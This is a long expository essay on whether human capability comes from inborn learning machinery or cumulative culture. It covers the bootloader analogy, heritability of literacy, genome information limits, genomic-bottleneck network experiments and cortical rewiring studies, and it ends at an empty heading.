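# Inborn learning machinery and cultural inheritance: where human capability comes from

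## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Newborns can do almost nothing that adults can, and philosophers have argued since Plato about where adult knowledge and skill come from. Psychologists, anthropologists and neuroscientists now study the question too. Biological inheritance gives every child a brain that can learn. Children then find some things out for themselves and get others from other people, including languages, tools and institutions. Some people compare the newborn brain to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer by loading a much larger one. On this view, nature gives all children roughly the same modest starting equipment, and they later acquire most of their adult abilities from a stock that earlier generations built up.

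The mariner's compass is a good example of such an inheritance. *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, by the evolutionary theorists Boyd and Richerson, traces its history. It began when someone noticed that small pieces of magnetite line up with the earth's magnetic field if they can turn with almost no friction. Chinese geomancers put polished magnetite spoons on smooth surfaces for divination. Chinese sailors later floated magnetised needles on water to find their direction at sea, and later still mounted the needle on a vertical pin. Europeans acquired this dry compass in the late Middle Ages. They attached a card with 32 points to the magnets and fixed the instrument at the helmsman's station, with a mark for the bow, so that he could steer to 1/64 of a circle. Compass makers replaced the box's iron nails with brass screws, cancelled the ship's magnetism with iron balls, and steadied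 the card with viscous liquid and gimbals.

A ship's boy could learn to steer by the finished compass without repeating any of this history or knowing why the needle points north. He was born with the beginnings of sight, memory and control of his hands, and with the means to learn from the man at the wheel, but with no knowledge of magnets. The inventors had the same kind of brain, and each altered an instrument that already existed. Even John Harrison, who spent 37 years building clocks accurate enough to find longitude at sea, relied on the standard devices of clockmaking and on tricks from other trades. Boyd and Richerson grant that one person may invent something simple in a single step, such as a knot that makes a loop in a rope, but they doubt that anyone invents a kayak that way.

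The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Boyd and Richerson quote, holds that the ingenuity of a cultural product comes from the people who invent and understand it, and that models of transmission explain only how ideas become popular. Boyd and Richerson say that culture, in this view, is like a library, which preserves books but does not write them. Both sides can accept that the ship's boy got his compass from other people, but they disagree about how large an improvement one mind can make.

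### What a bootloader does

When a computer powers up, its working memory holds nothing usable, and its processor can only run the instructions at one fixed address. The manufacturer has put a short program there, the firmware, which checks the hardware, looks for a disk and copies the bootloader from it into memory. The bootloader then finds the operating system, which is thousands of times larger, copies it into memory and starts it. On older personal computers, the first stage of the bootloader had to fit into a single 512-byte disk sector and contained almost none of the operating system, only the code to find and load it.

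Applying this to the brain means claiming that the inborn part is small next to what it brings in, contains little of the eventual content, and does not get far with nothing to bring in. It also means claiming that the same inborn part can bring in very different contents. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) quotes Boyd and Richerson, who point out that the same brain lets the !Kung live in the Kalahari, the Inuit in the Arctic and the Ache in the forests of Paraguay.

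*What Is Working Memory and Mental Imagery?*, a 2003 paper on the brain as a programmable machine, makes a related comparison between part of the untrained brain and the BIOS, the firmware of a personal computer, and considers how big this part is and what it contains. The paper suggests that it contains initial motivations that set the direction of learning, some initial programs for movement, and perhaps some knowledge of the external world. The paper's guess is that this firmware is the longest part of a full description of the untrained brain. So a loader can be complicated even if it is small compared with an adult mind.

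A simple inborn device might help a learner develop an ability that exceeds the device's own. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) gives an example from work by Shimon Ullman and colleagues on how a learner could learn to recognise hands. A crude built-in detector uses rough cues about how hands tend to look or behave to pick out many things that are probably hands. A separate learning system trains on those examples and becomes far better at recognising hands than the detector. This shows that the method can work in a computer, but whether infants use it was still under study when the paper appeared.

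The comparison also misleads in places. A bootloader copies a finished program into finished hardware. The language scientist Giosuè Baggio, in a passage reprinted by the news site Mind Matters (2022), argues that uploading a language to a newborn would not produce a fluent speaker, because the immature brain could not yet run it. A child has to acquire language gradually, as the brain matures. A bootloader also finishes within moments, whereas people keep learning all their lives. People also do not copy one another exactly. Boyd and Richerson, who give culture a large role, agree with their critics that each learner has to infer ideas from what others do and say. "Loading" therefore stands for years of learning, and the comparison does not explain how that learning works.

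### Innate, learned and cultural

The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses "innate" to mean "unlearned". In *Innateness in Mind*, he adopts a broad definition of learning as any process that extracts information from input according to a set of rules. Other philosophers would rather drop the word "innate". Paul Griffiths has argued that it conflates three ideas: that a trait develops in much the same way across many environments, that every member of the species has it, and that it is an evolutionary adaptation. Real traits often have one or two of these properties without the rest. Carruthers responds by treating all three as evidence that a trait is unlearned, not as the meaning of "innate".

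An innate trait is one that people have through biological inheritance and normal development, without having learned it. The definition includes normal development because a trait can be unlearned without being innate. For example, brain damage can make a man believe that an impostor has replaced his wife. He did not learn this belief, but no one would call it innate. Some innate traits mature after birth, and some do not last. Infants innately dislike bitter tastes, for instance, but many adults enjoy coffee.

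Learning machinery means the inborn parts of the brain that do the learning. It includes the rules by which experience changes the brain, the wiring those changes start from, and the rewards that make some outcomes worth seeking. People must be born with some of this machinery, because nobody can learn how to learn starting from nothing. Carruthers notes that empiricists, who trace knowledge to experience, accept this as readily as nativists, who think much knowledge is inborn. The two sides disagree about how many learning mechanisms there are and how specialised each one is.

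Individual learning is learning from one's own contact with the world, without copying or instruction. An animal that samples foods and remembers which ones made it ill is learning individually. *Animal cultures matter for conservation, but also to animals* follows the psychologist Cecilia Heyes in defining social learning as acquiring behaviour or information by observing or interacting with other agents or their products. Because the definition includes products, someone reading alone in a library is learning socially. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes most learning as a hybrid of the two, as when an apprentice watches, tries, fails and watches again.

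Culture is information that affects behaviour and that people acquire through social learning. A difference in behaviour between two groups is not enough to show that they have learned different things from others. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, founders of the school of evolutionary psychology that Boyd and Richerson criticise, imagine jukeboxes that play different records depending on local conditions. All the jukeboxes in Brazil play one tune and all those in England play another, although no tune has passed between jukeboxes. Tooby and Cosmides call such differences "evoked" culture, and they think anthropologists often mistake them for transmitted culture.

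Not everything learned is cultural, and treating the two as the same causes much confusion. Signals from the eye tune the visual parts of the brain as a child grows. This is learning in the broad sense, but no one teaches it and no earlier generation worked it out. In his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, the AI entrepreneur Jacob Cannell described the adult mind as 99.999% cultural, measured by its information content. A reader objected that cortex which becomes visual by receiving input from the eye has not acquired any culture, and Cannell conceded that he should probably have written "environmental". This correction weakens the claim considerably, because the environment includes light, gravity and solid objects as well as other people.

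Experiments on depth perception separate inborn ability from experience more finely. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes the psychologist Eleanor Gibson's "visual cliff", a raised platform with an apparently safe step down on one side and a deep drop on the other, both under invisible glass. Gibson and her colleagues found that rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side on their first exposure to light. Cats raised in the dark walked onto both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep side over the following days as their vision improved, even though the glass had held them up every time. The cats needed some time in the light, but they did not learn to avoid the drop by falling or from other cats. Reading, by contrast, also depends on vision but is plainly cultural.

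Cultural inheritance includes what children learn from other people without being explicitly taught. Spelke observes that very little of what children learn in their first six years comes through explicit teaching, and she counts their native language among the things they learn without it. A child still learns English or Chinese from the people who speak it.

Mesoudi and Thornton set four minimum conditions for cumulative culture: someone changes a behaviour or a product, others acquire the change by social learning, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat to produce further improvements. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but no later meerkat improves on the habit, so it does not accumulate. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way, because each gain stays in place until somebody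 adds the next.

Homing pigeons can meet all four conditions. In one experiment, a bird learned a route home and then flew it with a novice, and the experimenters kept replacing the more experienced bird of each pair over five "generations". The final routes were shorter than those of lone birds or unchanged pairs that had flown just as often. But finding a shorter route is hardly beyond a single pigeon's abilities. Boyd and Richerson set a stricter condition, under which cumulative culture in the full sense builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone, as with the compass. Researchers have not settled on one definition, and Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that cumulative change as such is not unique to humans.

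### Four premises

With these terms in place, the bootloader claim comes apart into four premises:

1. People share much the same learning machinery.
2. That machinery is general and holds little content of its own.
3. Most adult competence comes from cumulative culture.
4. A learner with more compute, meaning more calculation at its disposal, could regenerate what culture supplies.

People who accept everything else on the list may still reject the premise about regeneration. The bootloader comparison is consistent with either view, because a faster processor does not by itself write an operating system, but the comparison doesn't rule out a machine that could write one.

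Each premise could be true with all the others false. People might all inherit the same large set of specialised devices, which local conditions set differently, as with the jukeboxes. They would then share their machinery, but it would not be general, and culture would supply little. The few things they did hand down might be facts that no amount of calculation could recover, such as which wells failed in a drought a century ago. Alternatively, a population of solitary learners might be born with little beyond learning rules and appetites, which varied widely between individuals. Their machinery would be general but not shared, and they would get hardly anything from culture.

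Boyd and Richerson come close to believing in cumulative culture without believing that the inborn learning machinery is empty. They hold that every form of learning, including social learning, requires an innate psychology rich in information, yet they still credit accumulation with most complex tools and institutions. If people also differed greatly in this psychology, and if knowledge of compasses rested on centuries of trials at sea that thinking could not replace, only the premise about culture would hold. Whether a learner can regenerate knowledge depends mainly on the knowledge itself and the learner's powers. A powerful enough machine might rediscover the compass even if human brains turned out to be varied, full of specialised devices and only slightly shaped by culture.

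For this reason, evidence for one premise often fails to support a closely related one. The same kind of brain serves the !Kung, the Inuit and the Ache, which is good evidence that the learning machinery is shared. It is weaker evidence that the machinery is general, because a specialised inborn faculty for learning from other people would produce the same result.

The premise about culture can be stated more or less strongly. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) attributes only "a significant portion" of human intelligence to knowledge passed down through language, institutions, practices and artefacts. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, gives a rough argument for why the share could be large. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while natural selection takes a single step. Even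 if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes part of shared culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The one in 10,000 is an assumption, and nobody has shown how to weigh a small neural adjustment against a round of natural selection. Even if culture does accumulate faster, it may not account for most of human competence, because genes have been accumulating changes for far longer.

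### The main positions

Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* places theories between two extremes, the view that people are born with only their senses and general learning mechanisms and the view that the mind consists of many specialised parts. Defenders of evolved modules hold the second view. Pinker, in Edge's *Language Is a Human Instinct*, likens the mind to a Swiss Army knife whose tools natural selection shaped for the tasks of Pleistocene life. Spelke's theory of core knowledge is more moderate. It proposes at least six inborn systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry, that guide later learning. Cannell's universal learning hypothesis is close to the first view, since it holds that one general learning system produces all significant mental abilities and that little is inborn beyond learning and reward machinery. Theorists of gene-culture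 coevolution hold that genes and culture have shaped each other, so that the human capacity for culture is itself a product of natural selection. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich says in Harvard Magazine that this has gone on for more than a million years. Heyes's theory of cognitive gadgets, as summarised in the magazine of the Toulouse research institute IAST, starts from small changes to a "genetic starter kit" and holds that culture teaches children how to think as well as what to think.

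Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argues for substantial innate machinery, admits in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that no one knows precisely what it contains or how much of it is specific to domains such as language. He also cautions that a brain can start with elaborate wiring and still be extensively rewired by experience, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

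## What it means to ask how much is innate

Australian children begin compulsory reading lessons in kindergarten. In one study of twins there, genetic differences accounted for 84% of the variation in reading and spelling scores. Yet writing was invented only a few thousand years ago, and the children had all learned to read from other people. *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* (Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, 2022) uses this study to show how much such percentages depend on the society where researchers measure them.

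The question "how much is innate?" can mean at least four things: how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, how much of the information in an adult brain comes from the genome, how much people would lose without culture, or how much of the difference between humans and other species is inborn. The answers can differ widely. In those kindergartens, genetic differences explained most of the variation in literacy, although the genome contains no alphabet and a child without culture would never read.

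### Variation between people

Heritability is the fraction of the variance in a trait, within one population at one time, that genetic differences explain. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If genetic and environmental differences simply add up, then

heritability = V_G / (V_G + V_E)

where V_G is the variance due to genes and V_E is the variance due to everything else. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are much more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, genes probably contribute to its variance.

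Heritability describes a population, so a figure of 0.84 does not mean that a child gets 84% of her literacy from her genes and the rest from schooling. It also does not measure how much genes contribute to traits that everyone shares. Genes guide the growth of both eyes, but almost everyone is born with two, so there is hardly any variance to explain. Many of the people with only one eye lost the other through injury or disease. The heritability of having two eyes is therefore close to zero, even though the trait is plainly innate. In the same way, if all children inherited an identical device for learning language, it would add nothing to V_G, and twin studies could not detect it.

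Heritability can also change quickly while the genes stay the same. Swedish and Norwegian twins took the same kinds of literacy test as the Australians, and the heritability of their scores was only 0.33 in kindergarten. A year later it was 0.79, about the same as in Australia. Scandinavian kindergartens concentrate on social, emotional and aesthetic development, and reading lessons start in Grade 1. Before then, some parents teach their children to read and others do not, so the environmental variance is large. School reduces that variance by giving everyone similar lessons.

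This effect can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. If genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance and differences in home teaching contribute 8, heritability is 4/12, or 0.33. If school then cuts the environmental variance to 1 unit, heritability rises to 4/5, or 0.8. In practice, lessons may also increase the genetic variance, because children who would learn quickly can do better than others only once someone teaches them.

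Uchiyama and colleagues argue that culture changes heritability in partly predictable ways. Their main example is skin cancer. Pale skin burns easily, so where the sun is strong and people don't cover up, pigmentation genes strongly affect who gets the disease. Sunscreen, hats and shade reduce this genetic effect by protecting pale people most, which Uchiyama and colleagues call masking. Tanning salons unmask the effect because they harm pale customers more. Since most efforts aim to reduce skin cancer, the theory predicts that its heritability will fall as protection spreads. Uchiyama and colleagues know of no study that has tested this.

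Heritability also changes as a practice spreads. A new medicine or teaching method at first reaches only some people, which increases environmental variance and lowers heritability. Once nearly everyone has it, the variance falls and heritability rises. Uchiyama and colleagues therefore predict that traits people can learn from one another will be more heritable in culturally uniform societies than in divided ones. Research on schooling mostly supports this prediction. Genes explain more of the variation in educational attainment where opportunities are more equal, although some evidence contradicts this.

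A practice that masks genetic differences lowers heritability as it spreads, but it also raises heritability by making the environment more uniform. Unless researchers measure the size of both effects beforehand, the theory is consistent with either a rise or a fall in heritability. Researchers also have little data from outside rich Western countries. A review of twin studies published between 1958 and 2012 found that 94% of the twin pairs came from Western populations, and only 2% came from outside both the West and northeast Asia.

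The article drew 29 commentaries. Shuker and Dickins (2022), in *Measuring heritability*, agree that culture can influence the estimates, but they deny that estimates which generalise across societies are ever a plausible aim. Uchiyama and colleagues partly agree, since they also say that no trait has a single true heritability. They hope to generalise about how heritability changes. Burt (2022), in *Cultural evolutionary theory is not enough*, calls their model underdeveloped and objects that it leaves "culture" ambiguous and neglects social structure. The literacy study gives this objection some support. Uchiyama and colleagues describe it as a case of cultural diffusion, but Australian five-year-olds were in reading lessons because a government had made the lessons compulsory. Their reply, *Integrating cultural evolution and behavioral genetics* (2022), discusses misconceptions about heritability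 and culture and extends their framework to questions of power.

Mitchell (2022), in *Developmental noise is an overlooked contributor to innate variation in psychological traits*, points out that random events during development also make people differ. Two genetically identical embryos will not grow identical brains, even in the same womb. Twin studies usually count the resulting differences as environmental because genes do not explain them, but these differences are not learned, and many are present at birth. Some of the variation that heritability leaves out may therefore be innate.

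### Counting the information

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Each position in DNA holds one of four chemical letters, so it can store 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, so it can hold at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. This is a generous limit for the brain, because much of the genome is repetitive or has no known function, and the rest has to build the whole body.

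A genome could hold the complete wiring diagram of a very small brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table showing which neurons connect to which would have 302 × 302 entries and take about 90,000 bits, or a few times more if it included the strength of each connection. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

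The human brain is usually estimated to have about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is roughly 1.4 × 10¹¹, so listing the target of every synapse takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Because the order of each neuron's thousand or so targets does not matter, a more efficient list could save eight or nine bits per synapse, but the total would still be close to 3 × 10¹⁵ bits. Shuvaev and colleagues count only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and find the genome too small by five to six orders of magnitude.

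A genome can contain rules instead of lists, so learning does not have to supply everything the genome cannot list. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. For a grid of a billion neurons, a list of those connections would take about 120 billion bits, while the rule takes one short sentence. Chance can also fill in details, as Mitchell's argument implies. Under a rule that each neuron connects to a tenth of its neighbours at random, a full description of the resulting wiring would be very long, but most of that detail would be neither inherited nor learned.

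Two other estimates give a sense of how much people learn. Mollica and Piantadosi calculated in 2019 that an adult English speaker has learned about 1.5 megabytes (12 million bits) of information about the language, most of it the meanings of words. Zheng and Meister estimated in 2025 that people make distinguishable choices at about 10 bits per second in activities such as typing, talking and playing games. At that rate, 20 years with 16 waking hours a day comes to about 4 billion bits.

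| What is counted | Approximate bits |
| --- | --- |
| What an adult knows of a language | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| Twenty waking years at 10 bits per second | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Capacity of the human genome | 6 × 10⁹ |
| A list of every synapse's target | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

The behavioural figure is a poor guide to how much the brain can absorb. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in around a billion bits per second, and nobody knows how much of that the brain retains. To fill the synapse list from experience alone, the brain would have to store about 9 million bits every waking second for 20 years. The senses deliver enough data for that, but the required storage rate is nearly a million times the behavioural figure.

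### Testing the 99.999% estimate

Cannell's estimate that the adult mind is 99.999% cultural depends on which of these quantities is used to measure the mind. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* gives no calculation for the figure, but the synapse list gives a similar one. The genome's six billion bits are less than 0.0002% of the list's 4 × 10¹⁵, so over 99.999% must come from other sources. This calculation counts every detail of the wiring as part of the mind, and it counts everything produced by rules and chance as learned.

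The answer is very different with the behavioural figure. If a person learns 4 billion bits in 20 years and inherits 6 billion, only 40% of the total is learned. This calculation is unfair to Cannell, since most of the genome has nothing to do with thinking. If 1% of the genome is relevant to the mind, the learned share rises to about 98.5%. It would reach 99.999% only if the relevant part contained no more than about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, which is roughly two pages of text.

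Cannell might reply that the learning machinery should not count at all. The essay treats the brain as hardware and the mind as the software that runs on it, and holds that most of the genome's complexity goes into learning machinery and reward circuits. If all of that is hardware, the inborn part of the mind is only a few primitive routines for sensing and moving. But then the high percentage is partly a matter of definition, because the calculation would leave out any elaborate inborn machinery that a child's brain might contain for learning from other people.

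Cannell conceded that not everything in the learned share is cultural, and no one has measured how it divides between individual and social learning. By Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate, a whole language would take up only 0.3% of the 4 billion bits. Most of the learned bits in the calculation might not be cultural, even if all of them were real.

The amount of stored information is also a bad measure of ability. A table of the products of all pairs of numbers up to 1,000 has a million entries and takes up to 20 million bits, more than the estimate for a language. Memorising it would not enable someone to multiply 1,001 by 7, but learning long multiplication would, and those instructions fit on a page. Much of what culture passes on consists of compact methods like this, so a count of bits can understate culture's contribution as easily as exaggerate it.

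### Skills in a small genome

A rule for wiring a grid does not by itself produce behavior as specific as a spider's web-building or a rat's innate fear of the smell of foxes. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short description could also contain a particular skill. They used artificial neural networks, in which training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. One network performed a task, and a much smaller "genomic network" served as its genome.

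Each neuron in the larger network had a label of ones and zeros, ten digits long in the simplest experiment. For every pair of neurons, the genomic network took the two labels and calculated a weight for the connection between them. The genomic network had far fewer adjustable numbers than the larger network had weights, so it could not store every weight individually and had to capture regularities in them.

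The team looked for good genomic networks in repeated rounds:

1. Train the larger network briefly on its task.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the weights that result.
3. Use the genomic network's version of the weights as the starting point for the next round.

After 500 rounds, the researchers tested how well the larger network did with weights straight from the genomic network, before any further training. They called this its innate performance.

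The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. A network with random weights gets about 10% right, and ordinary training raises this to 98%. A genomic network compressed the larger network's 636,010 numbers 322-fold, to 1,973, and the network it produced got 94% right before any training. With only 613 numbers, innate performance was 79%. When the team shuffled the weights, performance fell to chance, so the skill depended on the particular arrangement of the connections.

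Harder tasks gave similar results. On small colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes, a 92-fold compression gave 76% innate performance, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, the compressed networks played well from the first episodes even at about 3,500-fold compression. Other networks controlled a simulated cheetah that was rewarded for running. When they started from random weights, the cheetah often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned nearly as much reward as running. Networks that started from a 4.9-fold compression made it run normally from the beginning, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%.

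The inherited wiring did not always help with later learning. On the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level but then improved along the same curve as networks that had begun with random weights. Wiring for handwritten digits slowed down learning to recognise clothes, as if the network first had to unlearn the digits. But wiring for the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as a full copy of the trained weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters. Most of the benefit came from the early layers, which pick out general features of images. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning.

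These experiments undermine the argument that a small genome leaves no room for innate skills, but they do not show that human brains have many such skills. The largest compression was a few thousandfold, on a video game, whereas the human cortex would need at least 100,000-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that their method could in principle compress much more, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. But the length of the labels sets only the minimum size of the genomic network, and the connections behind a complicated ability might not follow rules that such a small network could express.

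The method also differs from evolution because each round passes on what the network has just learned, whereas animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues call this biologically unrealistic but argue that natural selection has a similar effect, since it favours animals that learn a useful behaviour quickly and can eventually make the behaviour innate. In their simple model of selection, animals with high innate performance take over the population within several dozen generations. They acknowledge that the model does not explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long. Human infants are an extreme case, so a model in which selection always favours skill at birth must leave out something important about them.

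### Removing culture and comparing species

The most direct way to find out what culture contributes is to see what people can do without it. Stranded explorers and children who grew up without language provide some evidence, but what they can do depends on exactly what they lack. A stranded explorer still has his language and education, while a child who has never had company lacks affection and practice as well as inherited knowledge. A whole community that loses its tools may invent new ones.

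Even a perfect experiment would not yield shares for inborn machinery and culture that add up to 100%. A rectangle with no length or no width has no area, so it makes no sense to say that the length supplies 60% of the area. Similarly, to read, a child needs both a brain capable of learning to read and a writing system. Removing either one removes the whole ability, so in that sense each is responsible for all of it.

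People can also depend on culture for things their ancestors did without. Uchiyama and colleagues note that humans have jaws too weak and guts too short for life without fire and cooked food, yet humans have no genes for making fire or cooking. Their bodies evolved in a world where other people supplied these skills. Losing fire would therefore harm modern humans more than it would have harmed distant ancestors with stronger jaws and longer guts. The harm from losing a skill shows how much people now depend on it, which may be more than the skill added when it was new.

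Comparisons between species leave out whatever humans share with other animals, even if it is innate. Rat pups begin to form a map of space when they first explore outside the nest. Shuvaev and colleagues use this to show how the innate and the learned combine, since the tendency to make maps is inborn but the content of each map comes from experience. If human children have the same tendency, it is part of their learning machinery, but it cannot explain why people navigate by compass and rats do not.

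The inborn difference that matters could be small. A slight improvement in learning from others might, over thousands of generations, lead to alphabets and compasses, even though no gene specifies either. Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not develop the full range of human abilities, so inborn differences must play some part. This evidence does not settle whether the crucial differences are in learning generally or in learning from other people specifically.

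### Which meaning fits which premise

Researchers cannot test the premise that people share much the same learning machinery from heritability alone, because the premise is about how much people differ. Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic differences. A high figure shows that genetic differences matter in that population, but not whether the variation is large. Heritability could be 0.8 in a class where all the children learn to read within a month of one another, and also in a class where some take years longer than others. To test the premise, researchers need to measure the absolute size of the differences and compare it with what nearly all children learn.

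The premise that inborn learning machinery is general and holds little content depends more on what the inborn information does than on how many bits it contains. A few thousand bits could specify a learning rule that works on any kind of data, or a fear of foxes. Genome size cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the evidence has to come from what brains can do before they have relevant experience.

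To assess the premise that most adult competence comes from cumulative culture, we need to ask what people lose without it. The answer will be a list of abilities that disappear, weaken or survive, and any single percentage would depend on how someone weighted them. Comparisons with other species help show why humans accumulate culture at all, so they bear on both this premise and the premise about generality.

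Answering the question in any of these four senses would not show whether a learner with more compute could regenerate what culture supplies. Testing this would require removing the cultural inheritance and giving the learner time to rebuild it.

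## How uniform and how general the inborn learning machinery is

Inborn learning machinery could be uniform in two ways, and either could be true without the other. It could be the same from one person to the next, or it could be the same across the cortex, so that people use one mechanism to learn to see, talk and do arithmetic.

### From person to person

Makin and Krakauer (2023) observe in *Against cortical reorganisation* that all of neuroscience relies on the assumption that human brains are much alike, and that even researchers who study individual differences assume small variations on a common plan. The layout of the cortex's map of the body, for example, is largely settled by birth, even though the womb offers little variety of experience. Some features do vary. Most people process language mainly in the left half of the brain, but some healthy people use both halves or rely mainly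 on the right.

A shared brain layout does not show that everyone learns equally fast, and it is ambiguous evidence about how general the learning machinery is. Cannell acknowledges in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that anatomists find the same areas doing the same jobs in the same places, which seems to favour specialised inborn parts. But these areas also receive the same inputs in everyone. If signals from the eyes always arrive at the back of the head, a general learner there will learn to see in every brain. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to study brains in which an area receives unusual input.

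### One mechanism across the cortex

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, performs much the same basic operation everywhere. Its areas look broadly similar under a microscope, with cells arranged in layers and linked in narrow vertical columns. He argued that areas differ in function mainly because their connections to the rest of the brain differ.

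Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, defends a version of this idea in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026). He expects that a scientist who fully understood one area of the neocortex would already know much of what is needed to understand any other. He grants that areas differ in layer thickness, cell shape and wiring, and that older parts of the cortex have only about three layers, while the neocortex usually has six. He compares these differences to different settings of one algorithm, and points out that the three-layered cortex changes gradually into the six-layered kind. Two unrelated algorithms could not blend like that and still work at every step. However, areas with similar anatomy can differ in their fine wiring, so comparing them under a microscope cannot establish whether they start out with the same abilities.

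Cannell's universal learning hypothesis goes further. He thinks that, besides the machinery for learning and reward, people inherit only a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. The architecture acts as a prior, making some things easier to learn than others. In his account, the areas of the cortex resemble reprogrammable chips, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to direct information between them. He thinks development builds even the primary visual cortex, which has about 200 million neurons, by repeating a simple pattern.

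Cannell points out that a general learner may fail at a task because it lacks time or computing power, so a failure to learn something does not refute the hypothesis. This is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. His computational evidence is weaker than he suggests. Many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data, and Cannell calls this a proof that the cortex uses one algorithm. The result does show how strongly data can shape a learner. But if many algorithms produce the same features, we cannot infer from those features which algorithm the cortex uses, or whether it uses only one.

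### Seeing with the auditory cortex

In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of ferrets. They operated one day after birth, when the cortex was still at a very early stage of wiring. Without touching the cortex itself, they cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex, and destroyed one of the eye's normal targets. Nerve fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which sent visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

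In a normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to lines at a particular angle, and cells with similar preferences lie together in patches that form an orderly map. When the ferrets had grown up, their rewired auditory cortex contained cells that were as sharply tuned to angle as those in a normal visual cortex. These cells also formed a map, but its patches were larger and less regular. It also had fewer "pinwheels", the points around which patches for all the different angles meet, with only about 1.1 per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex. The long-range connections within the rewired area were partly like those of visual cortex and partly like those of normal auditory cortex.

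To find out whether the animals could see with this cortex, Sur's group rewired one side of the brain in other ferrets and trained them to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. The researchers then showed lights where only the rewired pathway could detect them. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights, and they lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. They could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, though their vision through the rewired pathway was less sharp than through the normal one. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than visual cortex.

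Makin and Krakauer accept these results but doubt that the auditory cortex took on a new kind of computation. Primary auditory and visual cortex both receive signals from the thalamus in the same layer, amplify them and sharpen contrasts between neighbouring cells. The two areas may therefore have been performing much the same computation all along. The behavioural tests also did not show that the ferrets used their new sensitivity to angle. Nobody knows what would have happened if the fibres had reached the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and has a different structure.

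This criticism only partly weakens the case for cortical uniformity. If two sensory areas perform the same operation on whatever signals they receive, Mountcastle was right about those areas, but the ferret experiments don't show that the same holds for the whole cortex.

Natural brain damage gives less support to the idea that any area can learn any job. Makin and Krakauer note that most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities. Some who lose language areas on the left learn to speak normally, and scans then show language activity in the matching areas on the right, which already take some part in language in healthy people. If any area could learn any job, we might expect new language areas to appear in a greater variety of places, although a defender of the idea could reply that only a few places have the right connections.

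### Blind people who use echoes

Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, scanned two experts while they listened to recordings of their own clicks. Recordings with echoes produced more activity in the primary visual cortex than matched recordings without them, but activity in the auditory cortex did not differ.

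The primary visual cortex of a sighted person contains a map of the visual field. Norman and Thaler (2019), in *Retinotopic-like maps of spatial sound in primary ‘visual’ cortex*, tested whether echoes could produce a similar map. They played echoes from eight positions between far left and far right to five blind people who were expert echolocators. In three of the five, the layout of responses in the visual cortex matched the normal visual map significantly more closely than it did in people who don't echolocate. Experts who were better at locating echoes had closer matches, although a correlation among five people is fragile.

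Cannell cites echolocation as strong evidence for a general learner, but Norman and Thaler's explanation also relies partly on inborn structure. They propose that the brain processes echoes using a map-like organisation that develops in the visual cortex even in people who have never seen. If so, the area can take spatial information from different senses, but its layout is already suited to representing space.

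Some blind people are clearly skilled at echolocation. García-Lázaro and Teng (2026) found in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation* that four blind experts located simulated echoes much better than 21 sighted novices, and improved with more clicks. Showing that the visual cortex is responsible for such skills is harder. In one study, magnetic stimulation over the back of the head doubled the number of errors blind people made when reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer warn that the effects of such stimulation spread through the brain. They also find it suspicious that stimulating the cortex that controls the reading hand impaired reading less.

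### Modules and core knowledge

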